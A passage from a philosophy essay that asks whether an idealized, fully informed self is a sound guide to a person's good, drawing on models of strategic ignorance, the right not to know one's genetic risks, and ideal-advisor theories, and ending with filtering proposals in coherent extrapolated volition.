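| She does not know | Writes, gains 3.5 | Writes, gains 6 | 4.75 |
| She knows | Quits, gains 0 | Writes, gains 6 | 3 |

Knowing the truth leaves her 1.75 worse off. Good's theorem does not apply to her, because she will act by a different standard from the one she uses in planning. When she plans, she counts the application as worth writing if her chance is above 0.4. When she sits down to write it, she will do so only if she believes her chance is above 0.8. Accurate information hurts her when it reveals a chance between these two numbers.

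Information can also help her by revealing that a task is hopeless. Bénabou and Tirole calculate its value as the gain from avoiding hopeless tasks minus the loss from quitting worthwhile ones. Suppose there is a 5 percent probability that the woman has no chance of a grant, and the other two possibilities are equally likely. She would still write the application without knowing which was true. Finding out would spare her 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 in wasted effort, but it would also make her quit in the 0.75 case, an expected loss of 0.475 × 3.5, or about 1.66, so she should still prefer not to know.

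Ignorance helps only if she is confident enough to start. If her chance of success were either 0.5 or 1, her average chance would be 0.75, and she would not write the application without knowing more. Finding out would raise her expected gain from 0 to 3, because she would write it whenever success was certain. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people who try to forget bad news about themselves can also end up too unsure to start. If a woman knows that she always forgets her failures, remembering none is no evidence of talent, so she may give up even when she is talented.

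She could also avoid the problem by committing in advance to pay a penalty of 0.30 as soon as she quit. She would then write the application even when she knew her chance was 0.75, because at that moment writing seems only 0.25 worse than quitting. She would never have to pay the penalty, and she could know the truth and still expect to gain 4.75. Carrillo and Mariotti's result depends on the person being unable to make such a commitment.

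In the models, ignorance can help a person keep to a plan, but in practice people often use it to break one. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment in which 58 percent of participants chose to ignore free information about the calories in a meal, and those at risk then ate significantly more. They seem to have avoided the information so they could enjoy the food without guilt.

### Would an idealized self need to stay ignorant?

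An idealized self with full self-command would value the grant in full, not at half, when it sat down to write. It would write the application whether its chance was 0.75 or 1, and would expect to gain 4.75 with or without the information. If there were also a 5 percent probability that the task was hopeless, finding out would be worth 0.2, because the self would avoid the wasted effort in that case and would still apply otherwise. Bénabou and Tirole show that, in their model, information never makes a person without the bias toward the present worse off.

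The actual self still has that bias, so she still has a reason not to know her true chance. This need not be a problem for extrapolation, because the idealized self can know that chance and still want the actual self not to know it. On Railton's view, it could then be good for her to write the application without finding out how well she writes.

The problem returns if a theorist gives the idealized self more knowledge without more self-command. That self would quit if it learned that its chance was 0.75, and if its wants determined what was good for the woman, quitting would be best for her. To avoid this conclusion, the theorist has to treat the halving as a fault and remove it.

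That is partly a judgment about what she should value. By the standard she uses when she sits down to write, knowing the truth is worth more than not knowing it (0.5 compared with 0.375), because it saves her from an effort that no longer seems worthwhile. In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, ignorance benefits all of a person's successive selves because the temptation recurs, so even today's self gains from the restraint of later ones. When there is only one decision, someone has to choose between the standard she uses when planning and the one she uses when writing. Her planning self seems the better judge if she regrets it every time she quits. But a man who always plans to work through dinner, and always decides in the evening that he would rather eat with his children, may judge better in the evening.

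### Can people deliberate without illusions?

Taylor and Brown's theory raises the question of how people make sensible plans if they need illusions to function. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, proposed that illusions weaken while people are deciding what to do and return when they carry out the decision. In their first study, 81 students either weighed an unresolved problem, such as whether to end a relationship, or planned the steps of a project they had already chosen. Across the studies, those who were deliberating saw themselves less favorably and as more at risk than those who were planning. People who had done neither usually fell in between.

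Peter Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney had found something similar in 1989 with a version of Alloy and Abramson's task. When a light that nobody could control came on often, people who had been planning a project thought they were controlling it, while people who had been deliberating did not.

This is fairly good news for extrapolation, because the idealized self has to work out what to want, and people seem to do that with fewer illusions than usual. It is the actual self who has to keep going afterward. However, deliberating also put the students in a worse mood, perhaps because they had been thinking about unresolved problems. The results also do not show that deliberation made each person accurate, since a student who thinks he is as likely as anyone to have a car accident may still be wrong about his own risk.

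An idealized self with full information would also have to give up far more flattering beliefs than anyone in these experiments did. Taylor and Brown say that people protect their opinion of themselves by treating the things they do badly as unimportant, or as things that most people do badly. A woman who learns that she is a poor organizer can tell herself that her judgment of people is more important. Her idealized self would also know how good that judgment was, and how often she had used it as an excuse. The small correlations between illusions and well-being come from people who still have most of their other flattering beliefs, so we cannot infer from them what would happen to someone who lost all those beliefs at once.

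Full information would also correct overly pessimistic beliefs. Dolan (2026), in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, reports a study in which people with depressive symptoms were unrealistically pessimistic about good things happening to them. Someone who wrongly believes that her colleagues despise her, or that her work has helped nobody, might find complete self-knowledge a relief.

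If the knowledge did make an idealized self depressed, the main worry would be that depression makes people lose interest in things they used to care about, which tests of accuracy do not measure. The errors that Yeung and colleagues measured would be less of a concern, because the idealized self would still have all the facts. For example, it could state exactly how much control it had over a light but have no wish to turn it on.

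## What does the right not to know one's genetic risks show about chosen ignorance?

Nobody can test what complete self-knowledge would do to a person, but people at risk of Huntington's disease can choose whether to learn one very important fact about themselves. Huntington's is an inherited brain disease that gradually destroys movement, thinking and emotional control, and is eventually fatal. Each child of a parent with the disease has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. A blood test can show with near certainty, often decades before symptoms, whether they will become ill. International agreements protect their right not to find out, and most people at risk have never taken the test.

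### What does the law say?

Article 10(2) of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), often called the Oviedo Convention, entitles everyone to know any information collected about their health. It adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed." Article 5(c) of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) calls for respecting each individual's right "to decide whether or not to be informed" of the results of a genetic examination and their consequences. The convention is a treaty that binds the countries that have ratified it, while UNESCO describes its declaration as a "moral commitment".

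Patients do not have to justify their wish not to know. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the convention, they may have their own reasons, and their ignorance does not invalidate their consent to treatment. For example, a man can agree to have a cyst removed without wanting to know what kind it is.

The right not to know has limits. Article 10(3) lets national law restrict both this right and the right to know in exceptional cases, in the patient's interest, and Article 26 allows restrictions that protect other people. The *Explanatory Report* gives an example of restricting each right. A doctor might withhold a fatal prognosis from a patient who wants to hear it, if hearing it immediately could seriously worsen his condition. A doctor might also tell an unwilling patient that she is predisposed to a disease, if she could not otherwise take steps to prevent it.

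### How many people choose not to know?

*22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016) reports 9,407 tests at the 23 British centers that offered them between 1993 and 2014, and estimates that 17.4 percent of adults with a 50 percent risk had taken the test. Studies that used the same method found 15.4 percent in the Australian state of Victoria and between 12.3 and 14.6 percent in Northern Ireland. In surveys before the test existed, most people at risk had said they would take it.

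Some of the more than 80 percent who have not been tested may not have chosen ignorance. Baig and colleagues point out that some people do not know a relative has the disease, and that others cannot easily travel to a clinic or take time off work. Some may be avoiding other people's reactions, as Player 2 would have been wise to do. For example, British insurers may ask for the result if someone wants more than £500,000 of cover, according to the clinical primer *Huntington's disease*. But the primer gives the lack of any treatment that slows the disease as the main reason for not taking the test, and *Non-Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* adds fear of bad news and worry about the effect on children.

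Most people who do take the test are not looking for treatment either. Baig and colleagues had data on the reasons of 4,743 people, of whom 70.5 percent wanted to reduce uncertainty, 57.7 percent wanted to plan their future, and only 9.6 percent mentioned hope of a future treatment.

Many people also say they would not want to know the future in general. *Cassandra's Regret* (Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero, 2017) reports a survey of about 2,000 adults in Germany and Spain. Between 85 and 90 percent did not want to know about bad future events, such as when their partner would die. Between 40 and 70 percent did not want to know about good ones, and only about 1 percent consistently wanted to know. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero argue that people refuse because they expect they would regret finding out. But the questions were hypothetical, and the surveys about Huntington's disease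 show that such answers can differ greatly from what people later do.

### What happens to people who find out?

*The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) reports on 135 people who had entered a Canadian testing program. At the time, testing could only raise or lower the estimate of a person's risk. The 58 people whose risk fell were less distressed at every later assessment than before the test. The 37 whose risk rose showed no significant change from their starting scores at any assessment, though their distress and depression declined slightly over the year.

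The 40 people whose risk did not change fared worst. Their well-being was lower than at the start, and after a year they were more depressed than either of the other groups. For these participants, bad news seems to have been easier to live with than uncertainty. But all 135 had sought out a testing program, so the results for these 40 are weak evidence about people who never wanted an answer.

A larger study, *A worldwide assessment of the frequency of suicide* (Almqvist, Bloch and colleagues, 1999), surveyed testing centers around the world about rare, severe outcomes. The centers reported on 4,527 people, of whom 44 (0.97 percent) killed themselves, attempted suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital after the test. All five who died by suicide already had signs of the disease, which itself affects mood, so we cannot simply attribute their deaths to the test result.

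The cases among people without symptoms are more troubling, because 11 of the 13 who attempted suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital within a year of the test had received bad news. If the result made no difference, we would expect only about half of them to have received it. People who were unemployed or had recent psychiatric problems were also at higher risk. So the news probably did serious harm to a few people, even though most coped.

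Good news can be distressing too. Huggins, Bloch and colleagues (1992), in *Predictive testing for Huntington disease in Canada*, reported unexpected adverse effects in about 10 percent of people who learned that their risk had fallen. For example, a woman who had decided not to have children because she expected to become ill might bitterly regret that decision.

People who choose the test may be better able to cope with the result, and researchers can't fairly assign anyone to learn that they have Huntington's disease. *Characterization of a Large Group of Individuals with Huntington Disease* offers a partial comparison because its researchers knew the gene status of 336 relatives who had never sought a test. On a scale of behavioral symptoms from 0 to 176, carriers averaged 12.7 if they had sought testing and 11.2 if they had not. Noncarriers averaged 7.8 if they had sought testing and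 6.5 if they had not. Average scores differed more between carriers and noncarriers than between people who had sought testing and people who had not, although people who expected to take bad news badly may have avoided testing.

The e4 variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but does not guarantee it. The American REVEAL trial, which Robert Green and colleagues reported in 2009, randomly assigned 162 healthy adults who had a parent with the disease to learn or not learn their APOE result. Over the following year, the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or distress about the test. Among those who learned their result, e4 carriers were more distressed about it than noncarriers.

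The trial does not show that everyone can safely hear such news. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* notes that the research mostly followed well-educated people for a year and excluded those with serious anxiety or depression. *Dementia risk communication* adds that volunteers for these studies are highly motivated and usually received education and psychological screening before learning their risk.

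People who only imagine a result expect to feel worse than the trial's participants did. In the survey *Interest in genetic susceptibility testing and disclosure of AD dementia risk*, people expected worry and sadness even when they imagined being told their risk was low. They may have misunderstood the scenario or already been worried about dementia. But if people generally overestimate how bad they will feel, some refuse to learn their risk because of that mistake.

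Knowing about a genetic risk may worsen a person's performance on memory tests as well as cause distress. Lineweaver and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Knowledge of APOE Genotype on Subjective and Objective Memory Performance*, tested 144 healthy people aged 52 to 89. Carriers of e4 who knew their status rated their memory lower than carriers who did not, and also did worse on a test of verbal memory. Noncarriers who knew their status rated their memory higher than noncarriers who did not, but performed no better.

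All the carriers had the same variant, so the gene alone does not explain why those who knew did worse. Perhaps they tried less hard, or worried during the test. But carriers were not randomly assigned to learn their status, and people who had already noticed memory problems might have been more eager to find out. If the knowledge did cause the difference, it affected how well people used their minds, which matters more for extrapolation than whether it upset them.

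### Can ignorance serve autonomy?

Most defenders of the right not to know base it on autonomy, a person's right to run her own life. Its critics think autonomy requires people to know their risks. Rosamond Rhodes argued in 1998 that people who are responsible for their own choices have a duty to inform themselves first. In 2001, John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argued that someone who does not know how long she is likely to live cannot plan the rest of her life rationally. In their view, ignorance leaves her less able to govern herself, so autonomy cannot justify a right to stay ignorant. Benjamin Berkman's *Refuting the Right Not to Know* (2017) also rejects the usual grounds for the right, and argues that doctors should normally tell people about serious genetic risks they can act on.

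Tuija Takala replied to Rhodes in 1999 that autonomy is a freedom and does not create a duty to make well-informed choices. A patient can refuse surgery for a bad reason, and the decision is still hers. Roberto Andorno argued in 2004 that choosing not to know is a way of exercising autonomy. He also based the right not to know on people's interest in avoiding psychological harm. But he thought that people must explicitly state their wish not to be told, and that the right can give way when withholding the information would put someone else in serious danger.

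The two sides partly mean different things by autonomy. Harris and Keywood are concerned with how well people are equipped to choose, while Takala is concerned with who gets to choose. A person could have the right to make a choice that leaves her less able to make later ones, just as she has the right to drink too much. Such a right would protect her freedom to refuse genetic information, but it would not show that refusing is wise.

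But refusing to know can be wise even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a woman with a 50 percent risk of Huntington's disease gives not knowing a value of 0. Knowing would help her plan, which is worth 2 to her whatever the result. Good news would also bring relief worth 4, while bad news would bring years of dread worth −10. The last row includes a hypothetical early treatment worth 3 to a carrier.

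| | Has the variant (0.5) | Does not have it (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not find out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds out, no treatment | −8 | 6 | −1 |
| Finds out, early treatment | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |

If there is no treatment, she is better off not finding out. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that getting information doesn't itself make outcomes better or worse. Here it does, because knowing would change how good her remaining healthy years are, just as knowing the ending changes what it is like to read *Murder on the Orient Express*. She also already knows that her risk is 50 percent, so she can plan for both possibilities.

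Whether she chooses well depends on how accurately she predicts her own reaction. If the dread would really be worth only −6, finding out would be worth 1 even without a treatment, and she should take the test. Harris and Keywood's argument is much weaker against someone who has talked to a counselor and to people who have received results than against someone who refuses in panic. It is also weaker when the information would change few of the person's decisions.

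### How can people refuse information they do not know exists?

People from families with Huntington's disease usually know what they are refusing to learn. But if a doctor finds something in a patient's genes by accident and asks whether she wants to hear about it, she learns from the question that something was found.

A patient can infer something about her genetic risk from being asked whether she wants to know it, and how much she can infer depends on whom doctors ask. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a dangerous variant. If doctors ask only carriers, a patient who is asked can be certain she is one. If they also ask one noncarrier in ten, being asked raises her probability of being a carrier from 1 percent to about 9 percent. If they ask everyone, whatever they have found, she learns nothing about her risk from being asked.

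Doctors can avoid the problem by asking patients what they want to know before anyone examines their genes. CORDIS's *UNESCO adopts international declaration on human genetic data* reports that UNESCO's later declaration also covers the choice of whether to hear research results. Researchers can offer that choice when they ask for consent. But early questions have to be general. A patient who says she does not want to hear about her genetic risks may be thinking of Huntington's disease, and might still want to know about a cancer that surgery could prevent. If the doctor describes each possibility in detail, she has to think about dozens of frightening diseases, including the one she wanted to avoid thinking about.

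In 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics initially recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genes for any medical reason also check 56 genes for dangerous variants and report what they found, whether or not the patient wanted to know. The College chose conditions for which early action could help, and argued that the duty to prevent harm outweighed the patient's preference. Patients who did not want the extra results would have had to refuse sequencing altogether.

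After strong criticism, the College changed its advice in 2014 to let patients decline the extra analysis beforehand. If a patient declines, the laboratory doesn't do the analysis, so nobody has to hide results from the patient. The list of genes has kept growing and included 84 by 2025.

In Iceland, the company deCODE genetics had DNA from a large share of the population and detailed family trees, so it could identify many carriers of a BRCA2 gene variant that greatly increases the risk of breast and other cancers. It could also infer whether some people who had never given a sample carried the variant. Its founder, Kári Stefánsson, wanted to warn carriers so they could have more frequent screening or preventive surgery. The authorities did not allow it, because participants had not agreed to receive results and some might not want them.

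In 2018, deCODE opened a website where Icelanders could ask whether they carried the BRCA2 variant, and tens of thousands did. This respects people who have thought about the question and do not want to know, but it treats someone who has never heard of BRCA2 as if she had refused too. A 2023 study by deCODE researchers found that carriers' median lifespan was about seven years shorter, so if she is a carrier, not being told may harm her greatly. Staying silent also decides for her, since either policy relies on a guess about what she would want. For a serious risk that people can reduce, telling her seems to me the better guess.

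### Do new treatments change the case?

As the table suggests, a treatment can turn a sensible refusal to learn one's genetic risk into a mistake. This may soon happen with Huntington's disease. Surgeons deliver the experimental gene therapy AMT-130 directly into the brain, where it is meant to reduce production of the protein that causes the damage. Its developer, uniQure, reported in its *Huntington's Disease* that the high dose significantly slowed the disease over three years.

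The evidence for AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, is still uncertain. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* explains that the main comparison was with similar patients in a separate observational study, not with a placebo group. According to Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026), the four-year results were not statistically significant. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted the application in November 2026 and aims to decide by May 1, 2027. A larger trial of about 200 participants is due to begin screening before the end of 2026.

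Approval would not immediately change the choice for healthy people at risk, because the trials treated patients who already had symptoms. Healthy people could still wait for symptoms and then seek treatment without taking a predictive test. The case for testing would become much stronger if treatment worked best before symptoms appeared, and Baig and colleagues expect future therapies to target people at that stage. Even the prospect of a trial can motivate people to get tested. The Dutch study *It seems enormously valuable to me* found that people at risk of an inherited form of frontotemporal dementia were willing, and often eager, to take a future test that would predict when the disease would begin. Most were also keen to join trials.

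For Alzheimer's disease, treatment has already made the genetic result more useful. Bradbury, Egleston and colleagues (2025), in *CONNECT 4 APOE*, report that APOE testing is now common among patients considering drugs that remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, because carriers of the e4 variant have a higher risk of side effects. If one of these patients refuses to know her result, she also refuses information about how safe the drug is for her. Her doctor could learn the result and decide for her, but if he then advised against the drug, she could probably guess why.

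Someone who said in 2010 that she never wanted to know her Huntington's status may have meant that she did not want to know while nothing could be done. The *Explanatory Report* says that doctors should take earlier wishes about treatment into account but need not always follow them, particularly if medicine has advanced since. The same reasoning seems to apply to earlier wishes about information. But the doctor cannot check whether her wish still stands by telling her that her result now matters, because that could reveal the result. He can tell all his patients at risk about any new treatment and ask whether any of them have changed their minds.

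### What applies to an idealized self?

The main reason for refusing a Huntington's test does not apply to the idealized self, because it would not live through the years of dread or the relief that could follow the result. Without the dread and the relief, knowing is worth 2 in the woman's calculation whatever the result, and more if there is a treatment. Her wish not to know is a reason not to tell her, but it does not by itself justify keeping the fact from a hypothetical version of her that could use it to work out what would be best for her.

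The wish not to know one's genetic risks might extend beyond not hearing the result. Some people do not want anyone to investigate their genes, or want to live with an open future that nobody has calculated. Others care only about not hearing the result themselves. We would have to ask the actual self which she means, and a filter based on her earlier wishes would have the same ambiguity.

Keeping a fact from one person also requires someone else to handle it. Some fertility clinics have tested the embryos of people at risk of Huntington's disease and implanted only unaffected ones, without telling the parents what they found. If every embryo in a cycle carries the variant, the clinic has nothing to implant, and the staff must either deceive the couple or reveal that the parent at risk is a carrier. If no embryo in several cycles carries it, the staff may suspect that further testing is unnecessary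 but be unable to tell the couple why.

An extrapolation that acts on the idealized self's wants could reveal a secret in the same way. Suppose the idealized self would want the woman to retire early only if she had the variant. She could then infer the result from advice to retire early. The procedure could give the same advice whatever the result, but then the idealized self's knowledge of the result would not help her. And to protect the idealized self from a dangerous argument, a person or machine has to examine the argument first to recognize the danger.

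It is harder to ask someone whether she wants to know something without revealing it when the thing is an argument than when it is a genetic risk. A counselor can describe Huntington's disease fully without revealing anyone's result, so a patient can understand exactly what she is declining. It is much harder to tell an altruist enough about an argument for egoism to let her make an informed refusal without giving her much of the argument. She could refuse whole categories in advance, such as anything that would weaken her concern for others, but she might then miss a sound criticism of the way she helps them.

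The medical evidence is also about a different kind of change from conversion. People who learn that they carry the Huntington's variant may save less, marry sooner or give up a long training course, but these are usually new ways to pursue what they already cared about. Wiggins and colleagues measured distress, depression and well-being, and Almqvist and colleagues counted suicides, suicide attempts and hospital admissions, but neither study measured whether anyone's values changed.

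## Does damage to the idealized self matter if it only gives advice?

A woman who refuses a Huntington's test could still benefit from the advice of someone who knows what it would show. Some philosophers treat the idealized self as this kind of adviser, so that the actual self can benefit from its knowledge without having to learn what it knows.

On the example model, the actual self should want whatever the idealized self wants for itself. On the advisor model, which Railton and the philosopher Michael Smith defend, the actual self should want what the idealized self would want the actual self to want. *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action* (Sobel 2001) attributes the example model to Sidgwick and Brandt and argues that it is mistaken. Suppose full knowledge would give a man a refined palate. His idealized self would want an expensive wine that tastes exactly like the cheap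 one to the actual man. On the example model, the expensive wine is better for him, but a good advisor would tell him to save his money.

### Why not copy the idealized self?

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, describes a woman who wants to see a film but doesn't know when it starts. She has a good reason to look up the time. Her fully informed self already knows it and has no desire to look it up. On the example model, she therefore seems to have no reason to look it up either.

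The mistake is an instance of the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope identified in many areas of philosophy in 1978 and Robert Johnson later found in theories of reasons for action. People make it when they define something by what would happen under a certain condition but overlook how the condition itself would change the result. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, describes a naive theory on which a person has a reason to do something if and only if she would be motivated to do it were she fully informed and rational. Being fully informed would remove her motivation to learn something, even when she obviously has a reason to learn it.

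The advisor model avoids this because it is based on what her informed self would want her to do given that she doesn't know the time, which is to check it.

An advisor can also allow for a person's lack of self-control. In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert (2016) discusses Smith's example of a squash player who has just lost badly. She is so angry that she would hit her opponent in the face with her racquet if she went up to her. A perfectly rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands. As an advisor, that version would tell her to leave the court and calm down.

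Sobel calls a reason fragile if a person would lose it by becoming ideally informed. One example is the reason to try a food worth tasting exactly once. Someone who has tried it doesn't want to eat it again, but would urge others to try it. In a more extreme case from Robertson, Emma's brain prevents her from deliberating soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it would cause endless pain to anyone who could already deliberate soundly, even about one question. An Emma who could deliberate soundly would refuse the pill, but could consistently advise the real Emma to take it.

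### Can an advisor recommend ignorance?

A fully informed self can want the actual self not to know something, even though it cannot itself set an example of ignorance. It could want the woman in famine relief to write her grant application without learning her chances. An idealized self that had read the egoist novel and remained an altruist could also pass on the facts about charities and tell her not to read the novel.

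With no treatment available for Huntington's, an advisor who knew the test result would want the woman at risk to take the test only if the result was good. This is not a problem if the advisor is just part of a definition of what is good for her, because nobody has to give her the advice. But if a doctor or an AI acted on the advice, it would reveal the result, just as advice to retire early would.

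Delivering advice can also do harm. The philosopher Kate Manne holds that a person has a reason to do something only if an ideal conversation with a wise, well-informed advisor would leave her at least somewhat motivated to do it. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, imagines a Mrs. Prideful, who cannot bear to meet anyone far more rational than she is. Such a meeting would depress her so much that she would lose all her ordinary concerns. When she is hungry, she has a reason to eat, even though talking with an ideal advisor would leave her with no desire to.

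Manne suggests handling some cases of the conditional fallacy with a very short conversation, in which the advisor says there is something worth finding out but does not reveal it. Hyun replies that this would not help Mrs. Prideful, because she would collapse immediately. Railton's version avoids this problem because the actual self never has to meet the advisor, so Mrs. Prideful's idealized self can want her to have a snack without meeting her.

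### What if the advisor's values have changed?

People addicted to heroin sometimes beg others never to try it. If a perfect forecast of the drug gave the father's idealized self a craving for it, that self could still want the actual father to stay away from heroin and look after his children. Similarly, an idealized self with nightmares about massacres might avoid all news of war without wanting the actual self to do so. The advisor model is an improvement in these cases because what someone craves or needs for himself can differ from what he would recommend to another person.

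But suppose the forecast convinced the father's idealized self that the bliss of heroin matters more than raising children. That self would then recommend the drug to him out of concern for his good. The altruist's converted self would likewise advise her to keep her money. If she didn't listen, it would want her to read the novel, because the novel would change her mind. An idealized self that had stopped valuing anything would have no advice to give.

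After dwelling on the money, the idealized self of Gibbard's civil servant might feel tempted but still want him to stay honest, or it might decide that honesty was not worth the sacrifice. The advisor model helps only in the first case.

### Can one advisor judge every possible life?

Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarize several further objections that Sobel raised in 1994. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, and her idealized self's outlook would change too. She would therefore have many advisors, one for each moment, and they might disagree. Picking one of them would be arbitrary, and combining their views would require a way to weigh them against each other.

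Other objections concern how an advisor could learn what every life is like. Sobel argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can bias how a person experiences another, as in his example of the first kiss. The most plausible solution he found was an advisor who lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end.

Suppose a woman could become a nun or a stockbroker. Her advisor lives in a convent for forty years and experiences the silence as peace. It then forgets this and spends forty years on a noisy trading floor. When both sets of memories return, the silence may seem merely dull. The advisor would remember the convent but no longer see it as a nun does, so its judgment might not be about the life the woman would have. Sobel also worried that the process might drive the advisor insane. We could insist on an advisor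 who stays sane, but anyone who could stay sane through thousands of lives might be too unlike the woman to set a standard for her.

Rosati doubts that such an advisor is a coherent idea. As Norlin explains, choosing licorice ice cream over peach does not change a person's tastes, but choosing a life of sympathetic attention to others develops sensibilities that a life of determined obtuseness would destroy. An advisor that fully appreciated both lives would have to change so completely from one to the other that it would have no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.

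Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest replacing the single advisor with a parliament, an idea they adapt from Bostrom. A procedure would simulate many versions of the person, each developing along a different path, and let some of them vote and trade with one another. Each member would live only one life, so none would need to forget anything, but none could compare its life with all the others. If most paths drove the person insane, a random selection of members could produce what Muehlhauser and crazy88 call "a vote by the mad". They think CEV could tolerate some errors like this, because an AI needs only a good estimate of what a person values, while a theory that defines a person's good has to be right in every case.

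A parliament would correct for rare damage but not for common damage. Suppose it has 101 members, and each independently has a 40 percent chance of converting to egoism on the way to full information. The chance of an egoist majority is then about 2 percent. If each member's chance is 60 percent instead, the chance of an egoist majority rises to about 98 percent.

### Might the advisor think the actual self better off dead?

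Sobel's last objection is that an idealized self might find the actual self's life so limited that it would think the actual self better off dead. A brilliant mathematician might feel this way about surviving with severe brain damage, even if she would enjoy her life afterward. The idealized self would be comparing the actual self's life with its own rather than judging how good that life is in itself.

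In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky suggested that this objection depends on a quirk of human psychology. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from their current position, and typically weigh losses 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as equal gains. Since this makes their choices inconsistent, an extrapolation would have to correct for it anyway. Yudkowsky would also give the advisor an accurate model of how the actual person experiences her life, so the advisor could see that a modest improvement would bring her great joy.

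The extra weight on losses cannot fully explain why the advisor would prefer death to an ordinary life. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 10, the idealized self's life is worth 100 and death is worth 0. Measured from 100, the ordinary life is a loss of 90 and death is a loss of 100, so death still looks worse even if we double both losses. The advisor would prefer death only if it compared the ordinary life with its own but treated death as no loss. Yudkowsky's remedy would correct this mistake too, because the advisor would have to score both outcomes on the same scale.

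The remedy would not help if the advisor had come to believe that ordinary friendships and jokes are worth nothing, because it could know exactly how much the actual self enjoyed them and still not care. Another commenter replied to Sobel that an advisor with such high standards should recommend raising the actual self to its own level, not killing her. That is better advice when she can be raised to that level, but it leaves open whether her present life is worth living.

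### Why should anyone care what the advisor wants?

Rosati's other objection is that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and she may not care what a very different version of herself wants for her. A woman without empathy might be unmoved by the wishes of an advisor who is a version of her with empathy. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who does not have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

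Railton thinks that advice from someone who knows more than you do and identifies deeply with your fate "is bound to have some commending force". This is convincing when the advisor differs from you only in what it knows, and less so when the advisor is the convert to egoism, who wants the altruist to be rich but no longer cares about the people she wants to help.

An obvious remedy is to require the advisor to keep the person's concerns. Tubert proposes such a rule in reply to Johnson, who objected that the advisor model connects reasons only with advice. On that model, a person can have a reason to do something that neither she nor her advisor has any desire to do. Tubert's advisor must treat as fixed the person's abilities and her basic desires, which are those that do not rest on other desires. For example, she might want to take the number 5 bus only because she wants to go to the beach.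 If that bus goes somewhere else, the advisor can disregard her wish to take it, but must take her wish to go to the beach as given. If the altruist's concern for hungry people is basic, even a converted advisor would have to take it into account.

This rule does select values, because it gives a person's present basic desires priority over any new ones that knowledge might produce. It would protect an egoist's selfishness as firmly as an altruist's generosity. The advisor also could not recommend the music festival to David for the sake of a love of music he does not yet have, unless David already wanted something more general, such as to enjoy himself. Zhuang sees a similar problem for Railton, who meant a person's good to be independent of their present attitudes. It is not independent if the advice depends on what the person already wants.

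Yudkowsky's comments on the same post suggest a more flexible rule. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, but he does not want that to count as a reason to give it to him. He would prefer an extrapolation that models how he would judge future experiences by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he does not yet have. David could then benefit from a new love of music if he already cared about enjoying whatever he might come to love. But Yudkowsky concedes that this mostly shifts the difficulty to working out what his current values are.

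That would be difficult even for one person, because people often have ideals that conflict with their desires. Rosati objects that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations, and so cannot properly address questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are part of her motivations. This seems right, but an advisor to a short-tempered father who wishes he were patient would still have to decide how much weight to give the temper and the wish.

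As Sobel describes it, Rosati's own proposal lets a person's concerns determine how to idealize her, but not what her idealized self will want. A way of idealizing her is appropriate only if she would care about its results when thinking as well as she normally can. David could accept an idealization that includes hearing a lot of music, even though he has no interest in music now. The altruist would presumably reject one that includes the egoist novel. This rule selects values less directly than Tubert's, but it could still entrench a prejudice, since the man brought up to despise his neighbors might reject any idealization in which he reads their memoirs.

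Sobel suspects that a person's concerns should not determine what counts as good deliberation. Even if every rational person wanted to see great art rather than cheap copies, it would not follow that people deliberate well only while looking at great art. Rosati can reply that she gives this role only to people's concerns about which ways of deliberating to trust, so a taste for art would not count. Sobel would still need another reason for requiring full information, and critics such as Enoch doubt that he can find one.

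Shemmer would limit the advice differently, by excluding any that rests on a change of desire the advisor could not justify to the actual self. The converted advisor could tell the altruist which charities waste money but could not recommend egoism. On a Humean view, facts never justify such a change in basic desires, so this limit would also leave the person's present ones in control.

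## What filters on the idealized self's information have been proposed?

Tubert and Shemmer would let the idealized self learn everything and then limit what it can recommend. One could also limit what it learns, or withhold dangerous information until it can cope. Most of the detailed proposals come from people who write about AI, because a machine needs an explicit procedure to extrapolate someone's values. Some of these procedures filter the information the idealized self receives, while others check its conclusions afterward.

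### Which influences and conclusions would CEV discount?

CEV models how people would influence one another as they grew up together, so harmful ideas could spread among idealized selves as they do among real people. Yudkowsky calls the ways in which ideas spread "memetic dynamics", and he writes that the extrapolated people might judge some of them not worth including. For example, the extrapolation would not seek out the most appealing trash-talk television show. He gives no test for exclusion apart from what the extrapolated people would want. That test is enough for trash television, since few viewers would want it to shape their values, but it is less helpful with a religious revival, whose converts would want its influence to count and whose opponents would not.

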